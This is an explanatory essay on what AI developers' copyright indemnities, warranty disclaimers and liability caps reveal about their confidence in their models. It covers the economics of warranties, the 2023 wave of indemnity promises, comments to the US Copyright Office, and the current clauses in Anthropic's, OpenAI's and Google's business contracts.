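# What AI developers' indemnities reveal about their confidence in their models

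## What an indemnity is and what it can reveal

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers sell businesses access to AI models that generate text, images and computer code, under contracts that divide the risk of bad output between seller and buyer. Since 2023 the main developers have included a copyright indemnity in those contracts. If someone sues a business customer because a model's output infringes a copyright, the developer will run the defence and pay. The developers also disclaim responsibility for whether the output is true. A publisher that prints a paragraph from a chatbot may therefore be covered if the paragraph reproduces someone else's textbook, but not if it gives the wrong date for a war.

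The contract alone is weak evidence that developers know copying to be rare and error to be common, though that may well be correct. A company's willingness to pay for a failure depends on how often it happens, but also on who suffers, who can sue, who could have prevented it and what the buyer insisted on. Contract lawyers have separate terms for several of these factors.

### The legal terms

An indemnity is a promise to pay what another party owes because of a specified kind of claim. The statute in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code* defines it as a contract in which one party agrees to protect another from the legal consequences of what either of them, or someone else, does. A software company gives an indemnity when it agrees to pay the damages its customer owes a photographer for infringement. An output indemnity covers claims that material the model generates infringes intellectual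 property, such as a claim that a generated logo resembles a registered one. A training-data indemnity covers claims that the developer broke the law by using data to train the model, such as a newspaper's claim over the use of its archive.

Small differences in an indemnity's wording determine when the customer can recover money. Under the default rules in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 2778*, a customer indemnified against "liability" can recover as soon as it becomes liable, while a customer indemnified against "claims" or "damages" must first pay them itself. This difference would matter a good deal to a start-up that couldn't afford to pay a judgment.

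An indemnity usually comes with a duty to defend, which obliges the party giving it to hire the lawyers and manage the case. This duty begins as soon as someone asserts a claim, according to Morgan Lewis' *Indemnify, Defend, and Hold Harmless* (2024). Thomson Reuters' *Indemnification clauses in commercial contracts* describes it as the broader of the two obligations because the allegations trigger it whatever their merit, so a developer with this duty pays to defend even a hopeless lawsuit that the judge later throws out. The rule varies by place. Akin Gump's *What Does “Defend, Indemnify and Hold Harmless” Mean* cites a New York appeal court that held a defendant's duty to defend to be no broader than its duty to indemnify, since the defendant was not an insurer. Unless the contract provides otherwise, the party with the duty controls the defence and chooses the lawyers, though it may need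 the customer's consent to settle (Colorado Bar Association, 2020). This control is valuable to an AI developer because a badly argued case against one customer could set a precedent for every model the developer sells.

A warranty is a promise about the quality of the product itself that the buyer can enforce. For example, a scanner manufacturer might promise to refund the price if the device misreads more than one barcode in a thousand. A disclaimer is a clause in which the seller refuses to give a warranty; a developer that supplies answers "as is" has disclaimed their accuracy. Indemnities and warranties differ in their remedies as well as their subject matter. Foley & Lardner's *The Art of Holding Harmless* (2019), written about supply agreements in general, notes that a warranty does not usually include a defence or legal fees, and that its remedies are commonly limited to repair, replacement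 or a refund. Indemnities are often unlimited and exempt from the contract's general cap on damages.

That ceiling is the liability cap, the most that one party can owe the other. Under a cap of twelve months' fees, a customer that pays $60,000 a year and loses $3 million recovers at most $60,000. Carve-outs can also shrink an indemnity considerably. These are circumstances in which it does not apply, for instance where the customer deliberately asked for a copy of a famous cartoon character. Fenwick's *Indemnifying for AI Output*, a law firm's advice to start-ups that sell AI products, recommends tying the cap on the indemnity to fees and including carve-outs for misuse, modified prompts and third-party data that the customer supplied.

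For AI, the most important distinction is between a third-party claim, which someone outside the contract brings against the customer, and a first-party loss, which the customer suffers without anyone making a claim against it. The usual indemnity covers third-party claims. Copyright infringement can lead to such a claim, because the rights holder is outside the contract and can demand money from the customer. Many factual errors do not. Suppose a furniture maker asks a model for the size of the Danish market, receives a figure ten times too high and fills a warehouse with unsold chairs. Nobody sues the furniture maker, so a promise to pay what it owes to others is worthless to it, and only a warranty of accuracy would help. The lack of a promise covering errors is therefore partly the lack of a warranty, and comparing "covers copying" with "does not cover mistakes" means comparing two different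 legal instruments.

Some false output does lead to claims by third parties. If a model accuses a named person of a crime, that person may sue the business that published the accusation. Fenwick separates infringement risk from content risk, which includes defamatory and harmful statements. A developer could write an indemnity for defamation in nearly the same words as its copyright indemnity, so the absence of a defamation indemnity is the closer comparison. The parties could also agree to a broader indemnity than usual. In the podcast *Indemnification Issues in the AI Space*, the lawyers Forrest and Gressel give the example of a licensor that pays the licensee if an AI tool causes "a specific kind of harm", which could include the licensee's own loss. They list inaccurate results among the matters still open to negotiation. The law therefore permits cover for error, and developers leave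 it out for commercial reasons.

### Promises as evidence of quality

Economists have asked since the 1970s whether buyers can learn about a product from the promises that come with it. They start from the "lemons problem", in which buyers cannot tell good items from bad, so all items sell at one price and sellers of bad items don't disclose the defects. A warranty can help buyers tell the difference because it costs a seller more when the product fails more often.

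Michael Spence modeled how warranties can signal quality in 1977. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes his model as one in which many sellers compete, the better ones offer larger warranties, and buyers who know the statistical link between warranty and quality can use the warranty as a signal. *Warranties* (Wehrt, 1998), a survey of this literature, shows the mechanism with two types of firm. Each has a production cost *c* and a failure rate *f*, and each failure costs the buyer a loss *L*. A firm that offers a full warranty must charge at least *c + fL*. As an invented example, suppose a careful firm spends $100 a unit and has 1% failures, a careless firm spends $90 and has 10%, and each failure costs $200. Without warranties, the careless firm can undercut the careful one by charging $90. With full warranties, the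 careless firm must charge at least $110, so the careful firm can win the market by charging $102.

Grossman's own result is stronger and concerns a seller with no rivals. For example, the seller might have a box that can hold up to 100 apples. If the seller says there are at least six, a rational buyer concludes there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer assumes the box is empty.

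The same reasoning applies to warranties. Suppose a product is worth *b₁* when it works and *b₂* when it fails. A full warranty pays *b₁ − b₂* on failure, so the buyer is equally well off either way and the failure rate doesn't matter to them. Sellers can therefore get the same price for a product with a full warranty, whatever its quality. A seller would gain by offering less cover only if its product failed more often than the terms of the offer suggest. Buyers who realize this treat partial cover as a sign of low quality and refuse the deal.

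AI output poorly meets the conditions of Grossman's proof, which would otherwise make every disclaimer of accuracy in an AI contract close to an admission of poor quality. The seller must know the quality of its product. Both sides must be able to verify the failure afterwards, which is easy for an invented court case and hard for a slanted summary. In the basic version, the buyer must also have no influence on whether the product fails, whereas the user of a model writes the instructions. Grossman also found it surprising that sellers do not use warranties more often, and remarked that one can buy theft insurance, though not from the company that sells the burglar alarm. Warranties are often missing even where the seller presumably knows its product well.

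A warranty can also be missing because buyers are mistaken about the product. Wehrt reports Spence's finding that if risk-neutral buyers systematically underestimate the failure rate, a competitive market offers no warranty, since nobody will pay the true price of protection against a failure they think unlikely. The disclaimer would then reflect customers' overconfidence in the model. Scheffman and Appelbaum (1980), in *Product Reliability, Warranties and Producer Liability, and Advertising*, also let sellers shape those beliefs, through the warranty itself and through advertising, so a prominent indemnity may be partly an advertisement. In their short-run model, misleading advertising about reliability can be profitable and informative advertising never is, although they leave out reputation and the law against deception, both of which would restrain a real seller.

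A rival theory explains warranties by what each side can do rather than by what the seller knows. George Priest, a law professor, published it in 1981, and an excerpt appeared as *A theory of the consumer product warranty* (1982). Priest argues that a warranty assigns each loss to whichever party can avoid it more cheaply, and assigns losses that neither can avoid to the better insurer. *Comment on A Theory of the Consumer Product Warranty* (Whitford, 1982) illustrates the first rule with refrigerator warranties, which exclude dislodged shelves because the owner can put a shelf back for less than a repair visit would cost. The second rule explains why sellers exclude knock-on losses that vary greatly between buyers, because a seller that covered them would have to charge everyone for the needs of a few.

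Both halves fit factual error rather well. A wrong number does little harm in a school essay but could cost millions in an engineering specification. The customer knows which it is writing and can check accordingly, while the developer usually cannot tell. Priest's reasoning would therefore leave the risk of error with the customer even if errors were rare. In *Should Consumers be Permitted to Waive Products Liability*, Choi and Spier (2010) also identify a private incentive for firms to promise lower damages at a lower price when accidents depend partly on the type of buyer. Low-risk buyers would likely benefit. If only one developer offered generous cover for error, it could expect to attract the customers with the most dangerous uses.

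Priest tested the theory on 62 product warranties from 1974. The length of a warranty had no apparent correlation with the product's expected service life, which is some evidence against the signalling view. Whitford accepted that relative cost matters but objected that Priest had shown only that it was one of several influences. About two-thirds of the warranties made the consumer pay to ship a defective product to a service centre. Consumers may have been able to bear that cost more cheaply, or manufacturers may have wanted fewer claims and expected few buyers to notice the clause. An AI developer's instruction to verify all output raises the same doubt, since it may be sensible advice, a way to avoid paying claims, or both.

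There is also the problem that economists call moral hazard: people take less care when someone else bears the loss. With warranties it operates on both sides, because, as Cooper and Ross (1988), in *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties*, put it, buyers cannot readily see the quality built into a product and sellers cannot see the care with which buyers use it. Wehrt sets out the conflict in two lines of algebra. Let the seller spend *x* on quality and the buyer spend *y* on care, so that the failure rate is *f(x, y)*, and let the warranty pay *w* out of a loss *L*. Ideally each side spends until its last dollar reduces the expected loss by exactly one dollar:

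−*fₓ* · *L* = 1 and −*f_y* · *L* = 1

Here *fₓ* and *f_y* are the changes in the failure rate for one more dollar of quality or of care. But the seller bears only *w* of any loss, and the buyer only *L − w*, so what they actually do is

−*fₓ* · *w* = 1 and −*f_y* · (*L − w*) = 1

The seller has the right incentive only if *w* = *L*, and the buyer only if *w* = 0. No warranty satisfies both conditions, so the usual compromise is partial cover.

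This trade-off is different for copied output and factual error. Customers have little way to discover that a paragraph matches an obscure page in the training data, so an indemnity for copying discourages few useful precautions. They can often check a date or a citation, but would have less reason to do so if they were fully covered for mistakes. A developer could therefore reasonably cover copying and exclude error even if the two happened equally often.

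Wehrt also distinguishes defects that affect a fraction of the units made from design defects, which affect all of them. A supplier that knows of a design defect will not offer a warranty against it. Every customer of an AI developer uses copies of the same model, so a tendency to invent facts resembles a design defect more than a defect in some units. Here the absence of a promise does suggest that the developer knows of a problem, provided it has looked for one.

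### What the cover costs

The expected yearly cost of covering one customer against one kind of failure is

**u × f × h × (D + qJ)**

where *u* is the number of outputs a year, *f* the failure rate, *h* the chance that a failure leads to a claim, *D* the cost of the defence, *q* the chance of losing and *J* the award. *D* stands outside the multiplication by *q* because a party with a duty to defend pays the lawyers whether it wins or loses. If a defence costs $1 million and there is a 10% chance of a $10 million award, a claim costs $2 million on average.

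The easiest factor to overlook is *h*. Golding (1982), in *Warranties as Signals of Product Quality*, pointed out that earlier signalling models assumed every buyer with a defective product would claim. In Golding's model, only a share of them do. The seller's expected payout then depends on that share as much as on the failure rate, and many different combinations of warranty and quality can persist in the market. Sellers also have no incentive to make claiming as easy as possible. For copied output, *h* is probably very small, because the rights holder must come across the copy, recognise it and think a lawsuit worthwhile, whereas a customer that has lost money through a false answer already knows whom to ask for compensation.

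The figures below are invented and show only how the arithmetic works.

| | Copied output | Factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs a year (*u*) | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Failure rate (*f*) | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Failures a year | 100 | 10,000 |
| Chance that a failure leads to a claim (*h*) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected claims a year | 0.0001 | 1 |
| Average cost of a claim (*D + qJ*) | $2,000,000 | $20,000 |
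| Expected yearly cost | $200 | $20,000 |

If the customer pays $50,000 a year, covering copying costs the developer a negligible share of that, and covering errors costs two-fifths of it. A developer with these costs would cover copying and refuse to cover errors, as developers do.

But the hundredfold gap does not come from the failure rate alone. With everything else in the error column unchanged, reducing *f* to 1 in 10,000 lowers the cost to $200. Leaving *f* at 1 in 100 and reducing *h* to 1 in 1,000,000 does the same. An outsider who sees only the contract cannot tell which difference the developer had in mind. The same is true within the copying column, where a model that copied ten times as often, at 1 in 1,000, would still cost $200 to cover if rights holders were ten times less likely to claim. The developer could make the same promise for both models, and an outsider could not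 infer either model's failure rate from the promise alone.

Two indemnities with the same expected cost may also differ enormously in what they could cost in a bad year, since a single court ruling could turn thousands of dormant failures into claims at once. An uncapped indemnity is therefore better evidence of confidence than one with a low cap. But it is still evidence about how much the developer might have to pay, which depends only partly on how often the model fails.

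### Four explanations

A developer may cover a harm because it knows the harm is rare. If so, coverage should depend on measured failure rates. It should widen as newer models fail less, exclude products the developer has not tested, and eventually extend to false statements if they become rare enough. Finding that a developer had promised to pay for a failure it had never measured would be strong evidence against this explanation.

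A developer may also offer an indemnity because it would face liability anyway. A rights holder who finds a copied passage can often sue the company that trained the model as well as the customer that published the passage. If the developer will be in court regardless, defending the customer adds little expense and gives the developer control of the argument. Cover should then grow where courts or legislatures make developers directly liable, with little regard to how often the model fails. Agents, AI systems that take actions such as running code or making payments, are a useful test because the law on them is unsettled. *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (Axios, August 2026) describes a possible division of responsibility among the model maker, the cloud provider, the business that deployed the agent and the user. In the same article, the law professor Ryan Calo expects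 courts to require proof of negligence and doubts that they will hold AI makers strictly liable, meaning liable without fault. A developer in that position has a fair chance of avoiding liability, and so has little reason to accept it through an indemnity.

A developer may also offer an indemnity because it controls a safeguard. It can run a filter that compares output with known text, which a customer without the training data cannot do. This follows Priest's logic, under which the loss falls on the party that can prevent it. If so, the contract would make payment conditional on the customer leaving the filter on, and developers would add new safeguards before making new promises. They might cover accuracy, but only where they control most of the task, including the model's inputs and how its answers are used.

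The remaining explanation is that buyers demand indemnities. If so, rival developers should make similar promises at about the same time, large customers should get better terms than small ones, and individual consumers should get little. Fenwick does report that corporate purchasing teams now commonly push AI risk on to their vendors. But the risks it lists include hallucinations (confident false statements by a model) and biased output as well as intellectual property. If demand alone determined what indemnities cover, developers should have offered some cover for errors too. Demand seems to explain why developers promise anything better than it explains what they leave out.

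These explanations overlap. For example, a filter that lowers the rate of copying supports two of them. The timing and conditions of a promise are better evidence of which explanations apply than the fact that it was made.

Refusals to cover a risk are harder to interpret. A developer that has tested its model thoroughly and found one wrong answer in a hundred will decline to cover error, and so will a developer that has no reliable idea of the rate. If the second developer knows only that the rate is somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, the invented figures above put the yearly cost anywhere from $2,000 to $200,000, which is too wide a range to set a price. Grossman's buyer can assume that an unlabelled box is empty only because the buyer knows that the seller has counted the apples. Both developers would sign the same disclaimer, but only the first can find out whether a mitigation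 (a technical or organisational measure against the failure) has worked, and only the first could sell cover for error at, say, $30,000 a year to a customer that wanted it.

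## The copyright promises of 2023

In the spring of 2023, most AI developers' public terms left customers with the risks of both copying and error. That April and May, Zuva, which makes contract-review software, read the terms of thirteen AI products, including its own. OpenAI, Anthropic, Stability AI and the image-generator company Midjourney all required users to indemnify them and gave no indemnity in return. Cohere, the only model developer in the survey that indemnified its customers, covered intellectual property violations and limited its liability to twelve months' fees.

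OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2023), dated 14 March, match Zuva's description. Customers had to defend and indemnify OpenAI against any claim arising from their use of the service, including claims about the output. If a greeting-card company had printed a generated verse and the original poet had sued OpenAI, the card company would have had to pay OpenAI's legal costs. OpenAI disclaimed any warranty that the service was accurate or non-infringing, and capped its liability at the greater of twelve months' fees or $100. It also gave customers ownership of the output and made them responsible for its legality. Zuva doubted that this would fully protect OpenAI, since ChatGPT distributes text whenever it answers a question, and distributing someone else's text can itself infringe copyright.

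These terms were unusual for business software. According to the law firm WSGR, software sellers often promise to defend customers against infringement claims because the seller is most likely to be responsible and best placed to fight the case. WSGR says AI developers were reluctant to do so because they had trained their models on scraped data whose owners were now suing, users could ask for infringing material, and nobody could foresee every use of a general-purpose model. Their reluctance also affected companies that built products on their models. Rally, which sold a legal drafting tool called Spellbook, warranted that it had the rights to its own technology but excluded any problem with OpenAI's intellectual property.

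Zuva suspected that many large customers had already negotiated better terms in private. Later in 2023, therefore, developers may partly have been offering every business a promise that a few had already obtained.

### From GitHub to Anthropic

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, seems to have made the earliest promise. According to the law firm Proskauer, GitHub agreed in June 2022 to indemnify users of its coding assistant, Copilot, against certain claims over generated code, provided they turned on a filter that blocks matches with public code. But Zuva's survey lists Copilot among the products whose users indemnify the seller and receive no indemnity in return. Proskauer and Zuva may have been describing different plans. GitHub launched Copilot for Business in December 2022, according to a legal complaint reproduced by HackerNoon, and by early 2024 GitHub listed the indemnity as one of the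 main differences between its plans for organisations and its plan for individuals.

The other promises came a year or more later, between June and December 2023. In the table below, the entries for Adobe, Shutterstock, IBM and OpenAI come from Proskauer, and the rest come from the companies' own announcements and terms.

| Date in 2023 | Company | Covered | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| June | Adobe | Commercial users of Firefly, its image generator | Non-commercial users |
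| July | Shutterstock | Enterprise customers using images from its generator | Other customers |
| 7 September | Microsoft | Paid commercial Copilots and Bing Chat Enterprise | Free and consumer versions; Azure OpenAI Service until November |
| 28 September | IBM | Customers using its watsonx platform | Use of other products |
| 12 October | Google | Training data for all its services; output of a list of business products | Output of products not on the list, such as the free chatbot Bard |
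| November | OpenAI | ChatGPT Enterprise and the API, through which other companies' software uses its models | Free ChatGPT and ChatGPT Plus |
| 19 December | Anthropic | Paying commercial customers, from January 2024 | Users of the consumer service Claude.ai |

The early promises covered narrow tools for writing code or making pictures. OpenAI's promise, Copyright Shield, was much broader because customers could build its API into almost any software. It was also somewhat improvised, since OpenAI had not yet fully updated its terms to include the details when Proskauer wrote about it.

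Google was the only one of these companies to announce separate indemnities for training data and output. *Shared fate* (Suggs and Venables, 2023) presented the training-data indemnity as a clarification of cover that Google already gave all its customers. The output indemnity extended that cover to what customers generated with the listed products. Some of those products could hardly copy anyone's work in a recognisable form. An embedding service, for example, turns text into numbers that represent its meaning. But the output indemnity also covered drafts in Gmail and images in Google Slides, so Google had not limited it to the safest products.

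Microsoft's promise was smaller in practice than it first appeared. Only some of its many Copilots were available to commercial customers at the time, as Foley (2023) pointed out in *Why Microsoft's Copilot Copyright Commitment may not mean much for customers (yet)*. A promise about products few people can buy costs the seller little in its first months, and the seller can watch for claims before sales grow.

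Anthropic described its indemnity as "expanded", which suggests that some customers already had cover. The new terms, which covered claims about training data as well as output, took effect on 1 January 2024 for customers of its API and a day later for those who used its models through Amazon's Bedrock service. The May version of Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024) leaves Claude.ai to a separate consumer agreement.

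Individuals got almost nothing from these promises, even when they paid. OpenAI, for example, left out ChatGPT Plus subscribers. If the same model had given a subscriber and a large company the same copied paragraph, OpenAI would have defended only the company. The rate of copying cannot explain that difference unless individuals ask for riskier things, which is possible. A simpler explanation is that companies have purchasing departments that can refuse to sign a contract without an indemnity.

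### Reasons given, and lawsuits pending

Microsoft gave the fullest explanation of its promise. In *Microsoft announces new Copilot Copyright Commitment for customers*, Smith, the company's president, and Nowbar, its chief legal officer, said that some customers were worried about infringement claims. They argued that because Microsoft charged for its Copilots, it should deal with any legal trouble they caused, as it had done with patent claims for roughly two decades. They also thought Microsoft, rather than its customers, should answer authors' concerns. They pointed to filters that made infringing output less likely, which customers had to use to be covered. They did not say how often the Copilots copied anything, with or without the filters.

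The other companies said less about their reasons. Suggs and Venables wrote that many Google customers had asked for explicit reassurance about training data. Anthropic offered its customers "increased protection and peace of mind". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a software developers' conference that the company could defend its customers and pay their costs. The remarks Proskauer quotes include no reason.

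Outside observers saw the promises as a way to remove an obstacle to sales. Foley read Microsoft's that way, and WSGR thought developers were responding to the worries of corporate customers. WSGR gave the example of Valve, which runs Steam, the largest online game store. A developer reported that Valve had rejected a game because the ownership of its AI-generated art was unclear. Studios have little reason to pay for an image generator if they can't sell the resulting games on Steam.

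The worry was based on real lawsuits. In November 2022 a law firm filed a class action against Microsoft and OpenAI over GitHub Copilot's use of public code, the journalist Benj Edwards reported. By the end of 2023 illustrators, Getty Images, the Authors Guild and anonymous social media users had all sued AI companies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The AI industry has a battle-tested plan to keep using our content* (2024). The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI in the last days of December, too late to have prompted any of the promises, but publishers had made threats earlier. In April Barry Diller, chairman of the media company IAC, was arguing that using copyrighted material without payment was grounds for litigation, the Columbia Journalism Review reported.

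These plaintiffs mainly sued the companies that built the models rather than the businesses that bought access to them. This somewhat supports the idea that developers indemnified customers against copyright claims because they would be in court anyway. Silicon Republic reported that by around the end of August, OpenAI was asking a court to dismiss claims in two class actions by authors.

But the timing fits this explanation poorly. The Copilot suit was already several months old when OpenAI issued its March terms, which required customers to defend OpenAI, so being sued was not enough to persuade the company to protect its customers. If the lawsuits contributed to the change, it was probably because they accumulated and frightened buyers.

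### What the companies told the Copyright Office

While several developers were promising to protect customers, they were also telling the US government that users should be responsible for infringing output. They were responding to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023), a notice of 30 August that asked for public comments. The office had received more than 9,700 comments by early November, according to Bloomberg Law's *Top AI Firms Tell Copyright Office Model Training is Fair Use* (2023).

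In its comment of 30 October, OpenAI argued that, for claims about output, "the analysis starts with the user", because a model produces nothing without a prompt and the prompt influences the result. Cartoon Brew's *Tech Giants Say That Users Of Their Software Should Be Held Responsible* quotes this reasoning. OpenAI announced Copyright Shield the following month.

Google went further, arguing that when a user prompts a system to produce an infringing output, any liability should fall on the user, whose deliberate act caused the infringement. It said a strict liability rule would impose "crushing liability" on developers even if they had taken reasonable precautions. Under such a rule, it added, people would not have legal access to photocopiers or personal computers.

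Microsoft's *Notice of Inquiry and Request for Comment re Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2023), also dated 30 October, takes both positions. It compares AI to a photocopier or a camera and says that "users must take responsibility for using the tools responsibly and as designed". On the next page it cites Microsoft's own indemnity, which it calls a strong incentive for customers to adopt responsible practices. Less than eight weeks earlier, Smith and Nowbar had written that "the copyright liability of our products is ours to shoulder, not theirs".

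A developer can say that the law should hold users liable and still volunteer to pay on behalf of some of them. Cartoon Brew thought that the indemnities confused the issue, but the two positions are legally compatible, because an indemnity is useful only if the customer may owe something.

An indemnity gives the developer control over the terms. Google's indemnity covered customers of the listed products who had not deliberately infringed and who used the tools Google provided, for instance to cite sources. If the law made Google directly liable for all infringing output, rights holders could also sue it over output from the free Bard service, and no condition in a customer's contract would prevent them. A company could therefore reasonably offer the indemnity while opposing such a law.

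Taken at face value, these submissions count against the idea that developers gave indemnities because they expected to be liable anyway, since the developers were telling a government office that they should not be liable. But the submissions were advocacy, and rights holders had a serious reply. Google had invoked the Supreme Court's *Sony* decision, which protected the maker of a video recorder from liability for its customers' copying because the machine had substantial lawful uses. Copyright Alliance's *Reply Comments* (2023) objected that a video recorder has no connection to any copyrighted work when it is sold and that its maker cannot control it afterwards. An AI developer, by contrast, trains its model on copyrighted works and often keeps running the service, so it can add safeguards or block a user.

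Control matters here because of vicarious infringement, a doctrine under which a company may be liable for someone else's infringement if it has the right and ability to supervise the activity and profits from it directly. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, did not say that developers would always be liable on this basis, and accepted that courts might consider the steps they had taken against infringement. A filter's legal effect is therefore ambiguous, because it prevents some copying but also helps to show that the developer can supervise what its users do. A developer's lawyers would have good reason to want to handle that argument themselves in every case, including cases against customers.

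### What changed between March and December

Microsoft, Google and Anthropic cited no measurement of copying when they announced their indemnities. A developer that had found that its model almost never copied would have had a strong reason to mention it, but the companies may have had test results that they kept private.

In comments to the Copyright Office, developers described copying as uncommon. OpenAI wrote that its models were "unlikely to duplicate training data" and that developers regarded memorisation, the verbatim repetition of training data, as a bug to correct. Google also called it a bug and said developers were removing duplicates from training data to reduce it. BSA, a software trade group, said that a well-designed model trained on enough data should never produce close copies, or should do so only in the rarest circumstances.

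The Association of American Publishers' *Reply Comments* (2023) collected these statements to dispute them, arguing that memorisation is inherent in generative models and that precautions might never be completely effective. None of the quoted statements includes a failure rate. The AI companies were also defending the legality of training at the time, and it helped their case to say that models seldom reproduce their training data.

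The plaintiffs in the Copilot case say GitHub claimed that Copilot reproduced code verbatim only 1% of the time. They objected that small cosmetic changes let copied code pass a filter for verbatim matches. In August 2023, GitHub (2023) itself called a match with public code a "rare case".

A rate of one in a hundred still means many matches for a tool that more than a million developers had used. The invented example in the previous section used that rate for factual errors rather than copying. GitHub could probably afford to cover copying because its filter removed many of the matches and few of the rest would lead to a claim. Its promise is therefore better evidence that the filter was useful than that copying was rare.

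In August, just before Microsoft's September promise, GitHub began a private test of a feature that shows developers where matching public code appears and under what licence, which helped them decide what to do about a match. This was the closest thing to a technical advance at the time, but it was also a safeguard. It applied only to code, so it cannot explain why Microsoft also covered documents and presentations.

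The evidence that competitors influenced one another is much better. Google announced its indemnities five weeks after Microsoft and used the same sentence to tell customers that if someone challenged them on copyright grounds, "we will assume responsibility for the potential legal risks involved". On 15 November Microsoft extended its promise to the Azure OpenAI Service, through which it sells access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI had announced cover for its own API that month, so without the extension a customer could have got better protection by buying directly from OpenAI.

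Kinsella (2024), in *Anthropic Adds Legal Protections for Users*, called Anthropic's decision to offer copyright protection "probably necessary" because OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and others already did. Proskauer wrote that copyright protection for certain customers had become standard over the year.

The concerns that WSGR listed remained in December. Courts had not settled whether training was lawful, users could still ask for infringing material, and the models were as general as ever. The developers addressed some of these risks in the terms of the indemnities, by excluding customers who deliberately infringed or, in Microsoft's case, did not use the filters. Their willingness to indemnify customers had changed much more than what they had published about how often their models copied.

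Demand and competition explain how quickly the companies offered indemnities better than they explain why the indemnities covered copyright. Habit may be part of the reason. Microsoft and Google already gave intellectual property indemnities for their other software and could extend them to cover output, but they had no similar clause for false statements. None of the three companies' announcements offered protection against factual error. In its March 2023 terms, OpenAI had told customers to check the accuracy of output themselves. In its May 2024 terms, which included the new copyright indemnity, Anthropic required customers to warn their users that factual claims might be false.

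## What current contracts cover: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google

Three years after the promises of 2023, the standard business contracts of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google still cover copying but not errors in the models' output. They also exclude some customers, products and uses. These exclusions are better evidence of the developers' reasons than the promises are, because some of them treat two customers, or two products, differently even though both rely on the same model.

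### Anthropic's clauses

Anthropic's Commercial Terms of Service, as they stood on 23 November 2026, deal with bad output in five main clauses. Clause D.3 makes the customer responsible for deciding whether an output suits its purpose and whether a person should review it first. The customer must also accept, and tell its own users, that factual statements in the output may be false and need independent checking. A travel agency that builds a visa assistant on Anthropic's Claude must therefore give holidaymakers that warning.

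Under the indemnity in clause K.1, Anthropic will defend a customer if a third party alleges that the customer's paid use of the service, or the resulting output, violates an intellectual property right. Anthropic will also pay any judgment, or any settlement it has approved. The indemnity covers claims about the data Anthropic used for training, but not the customer's other costs. For example, if a rights holder sued a publisher over a copied chapter, Anthropic would pay for the defence and the judgment, but not for destroying the printed copies.

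Under clause K.3, Anthropic will not pay to the extent that a claim arises from the customer's prompts or data, from the customer's changes to the output, from combining the output with other technology or content, or from a use that the customer knew or should have known would infringe. The clause also excludes claims that the customer used a patented invention contained in an output, and trademark claims based on using an output in trade. The words "to the extent" limit each exclusion to the part of a claim it covers. If a court awarded $4 million over a book, and $1 million of that was for a photograph the publisher had added, Anthropic would still owe the other $3 million.

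In clause L.2, Anthropic supplies the output "as is" and disclaims any warranty that it is accurate, complete, error-free or non-infringing, even though the same contract contains the indemnity for infringement. Anthropic therefore promises to deal with lawsuits over Claude's copying without promising that Claude won't copy, and it pays nothing for copies that nobody notices.

Clause L.3 limits what either party can owe the other. It excludes lost profits and other indirect losses, and caps the rest at the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. The cap applies even to negligence, as far as the law allows, but not to the indemnity.

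### A $4 million loss

If a publisher that pays Anthropic $300,000 a year lost $4 million because of something Claude wrote, the amount it could recover would depend almost entirely on the kind of loss.

| Cause of the $4 million loss | Would Anthropic run the defence? | Owed under the indemnity | Most the publisher could recover on another legal ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| A novelist wins a copyright judgment | Yes | $4 million | Not needed |
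| The publisher relies on a false output | Nobody has sued | Nothing | $300,000, without lost profits |
| A person wins a defamation judgment | No | Nothing | $300,000, without lost profits |

In the copyright case, Claude has reproduced several pages of a novel in a story collection. Anthropic would have to pay for the defence and the whole judgment, which is more than thirteen years of the publisher's fees. The publisher must tell Anthropic about the claim promptly and cooperate, but failing to do so excuses Anthropic only if it seriously harms the defence. Anthropic chooses the lawyers and the strategy. The publisher can reject a settlement that would make it admit wrongdoing or accept a continuing obligation. It would lose cover if an editor had pasted the novel into the prompt and Claude had copied the pages from there.

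In the second case, the publisher asks Claude for next year's public holidays and prints a calendar with Easter in the wrong week. Shops send the calendars back. The indemnity doesn't apply because nobody has sued the publisher, and Anthropic gave no warranty that the date was right. The publisher might argue that Anthropic was negligent, but under clause D.3 the publisher was supposed to check the date. Even if the argument succeeded, the contract would exclude lost profits and cap any other damages at $300,000, which is 7.5% of the loss.

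The defamation case is closer to the copyright case, because an outsider again has a claim over words the model produced. Claude falsely writes that a living businesswoman served time for fraud, the publisher prints it, and she sues and wins. But clause K.1 covers only intellectual property, so Anthropic doesn't have to defend the publisher or pay the judgment.

The publisher could even end up paying Anthropic's costs. Clause K.2 requires a customer to defend and indemnify Anthropic against third-party claims related to the customer's inputs. If the businesswoman sued Anthropic too, Anthropic could argue that her claim related to the publisher's prompt. An arbitrator might not read the clause that broadly, but if one did, the twelve-month cap would not limit the publisher's liability, because it doesn't apply to either side's indemnity.

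Anthropic could have covered defamation by adding a few words to K.1, but the contract doesn't show why it didn't. It may think that defamatory statements are more common than copied passages, or that they lead to more expensive claims. It may also expect a publisher to look up a criminal conviction before printing it.

### How OpenAI and Google differ

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, contain a similar indemnity for customers of its API and of three versions of ChatGPT: Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare. The indemnity has six carve-outs. OpenAI will not pay if:

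- the customer or its users knew, or should have known, that the output was infringing or likely to infringe;
- they disabled, ignored or did not use OpenAI's citation, filtering or safety features;
- someone modified the output, or used it in combination with products that OpenAI did not provide;
- they had no right to use the input, or the files with which they fine-tuned (further trained) the model;
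- the claim is about a trademark and arises from using the output in trade;
- the output comes from a third party's offering.

The general contract behind these terms would treat the publisher's three losses much as Anthropic's would. The May 2025 version makes the customer solely responsible for judging accuracy, gives no warranty that output will be accurate, and caps OpenAI's liability at twelve months' fees, except under the output indemnity, which is uncapped. It is slightly more generous than Anthropic's contract because OpenAI warrants that its services will match their documentation in all material respects and does not apply the cap to gross negligence. Neither difference would be likely to help with the calendar unless the documentation had promised correct dates or OpenAI had been extremely careless.

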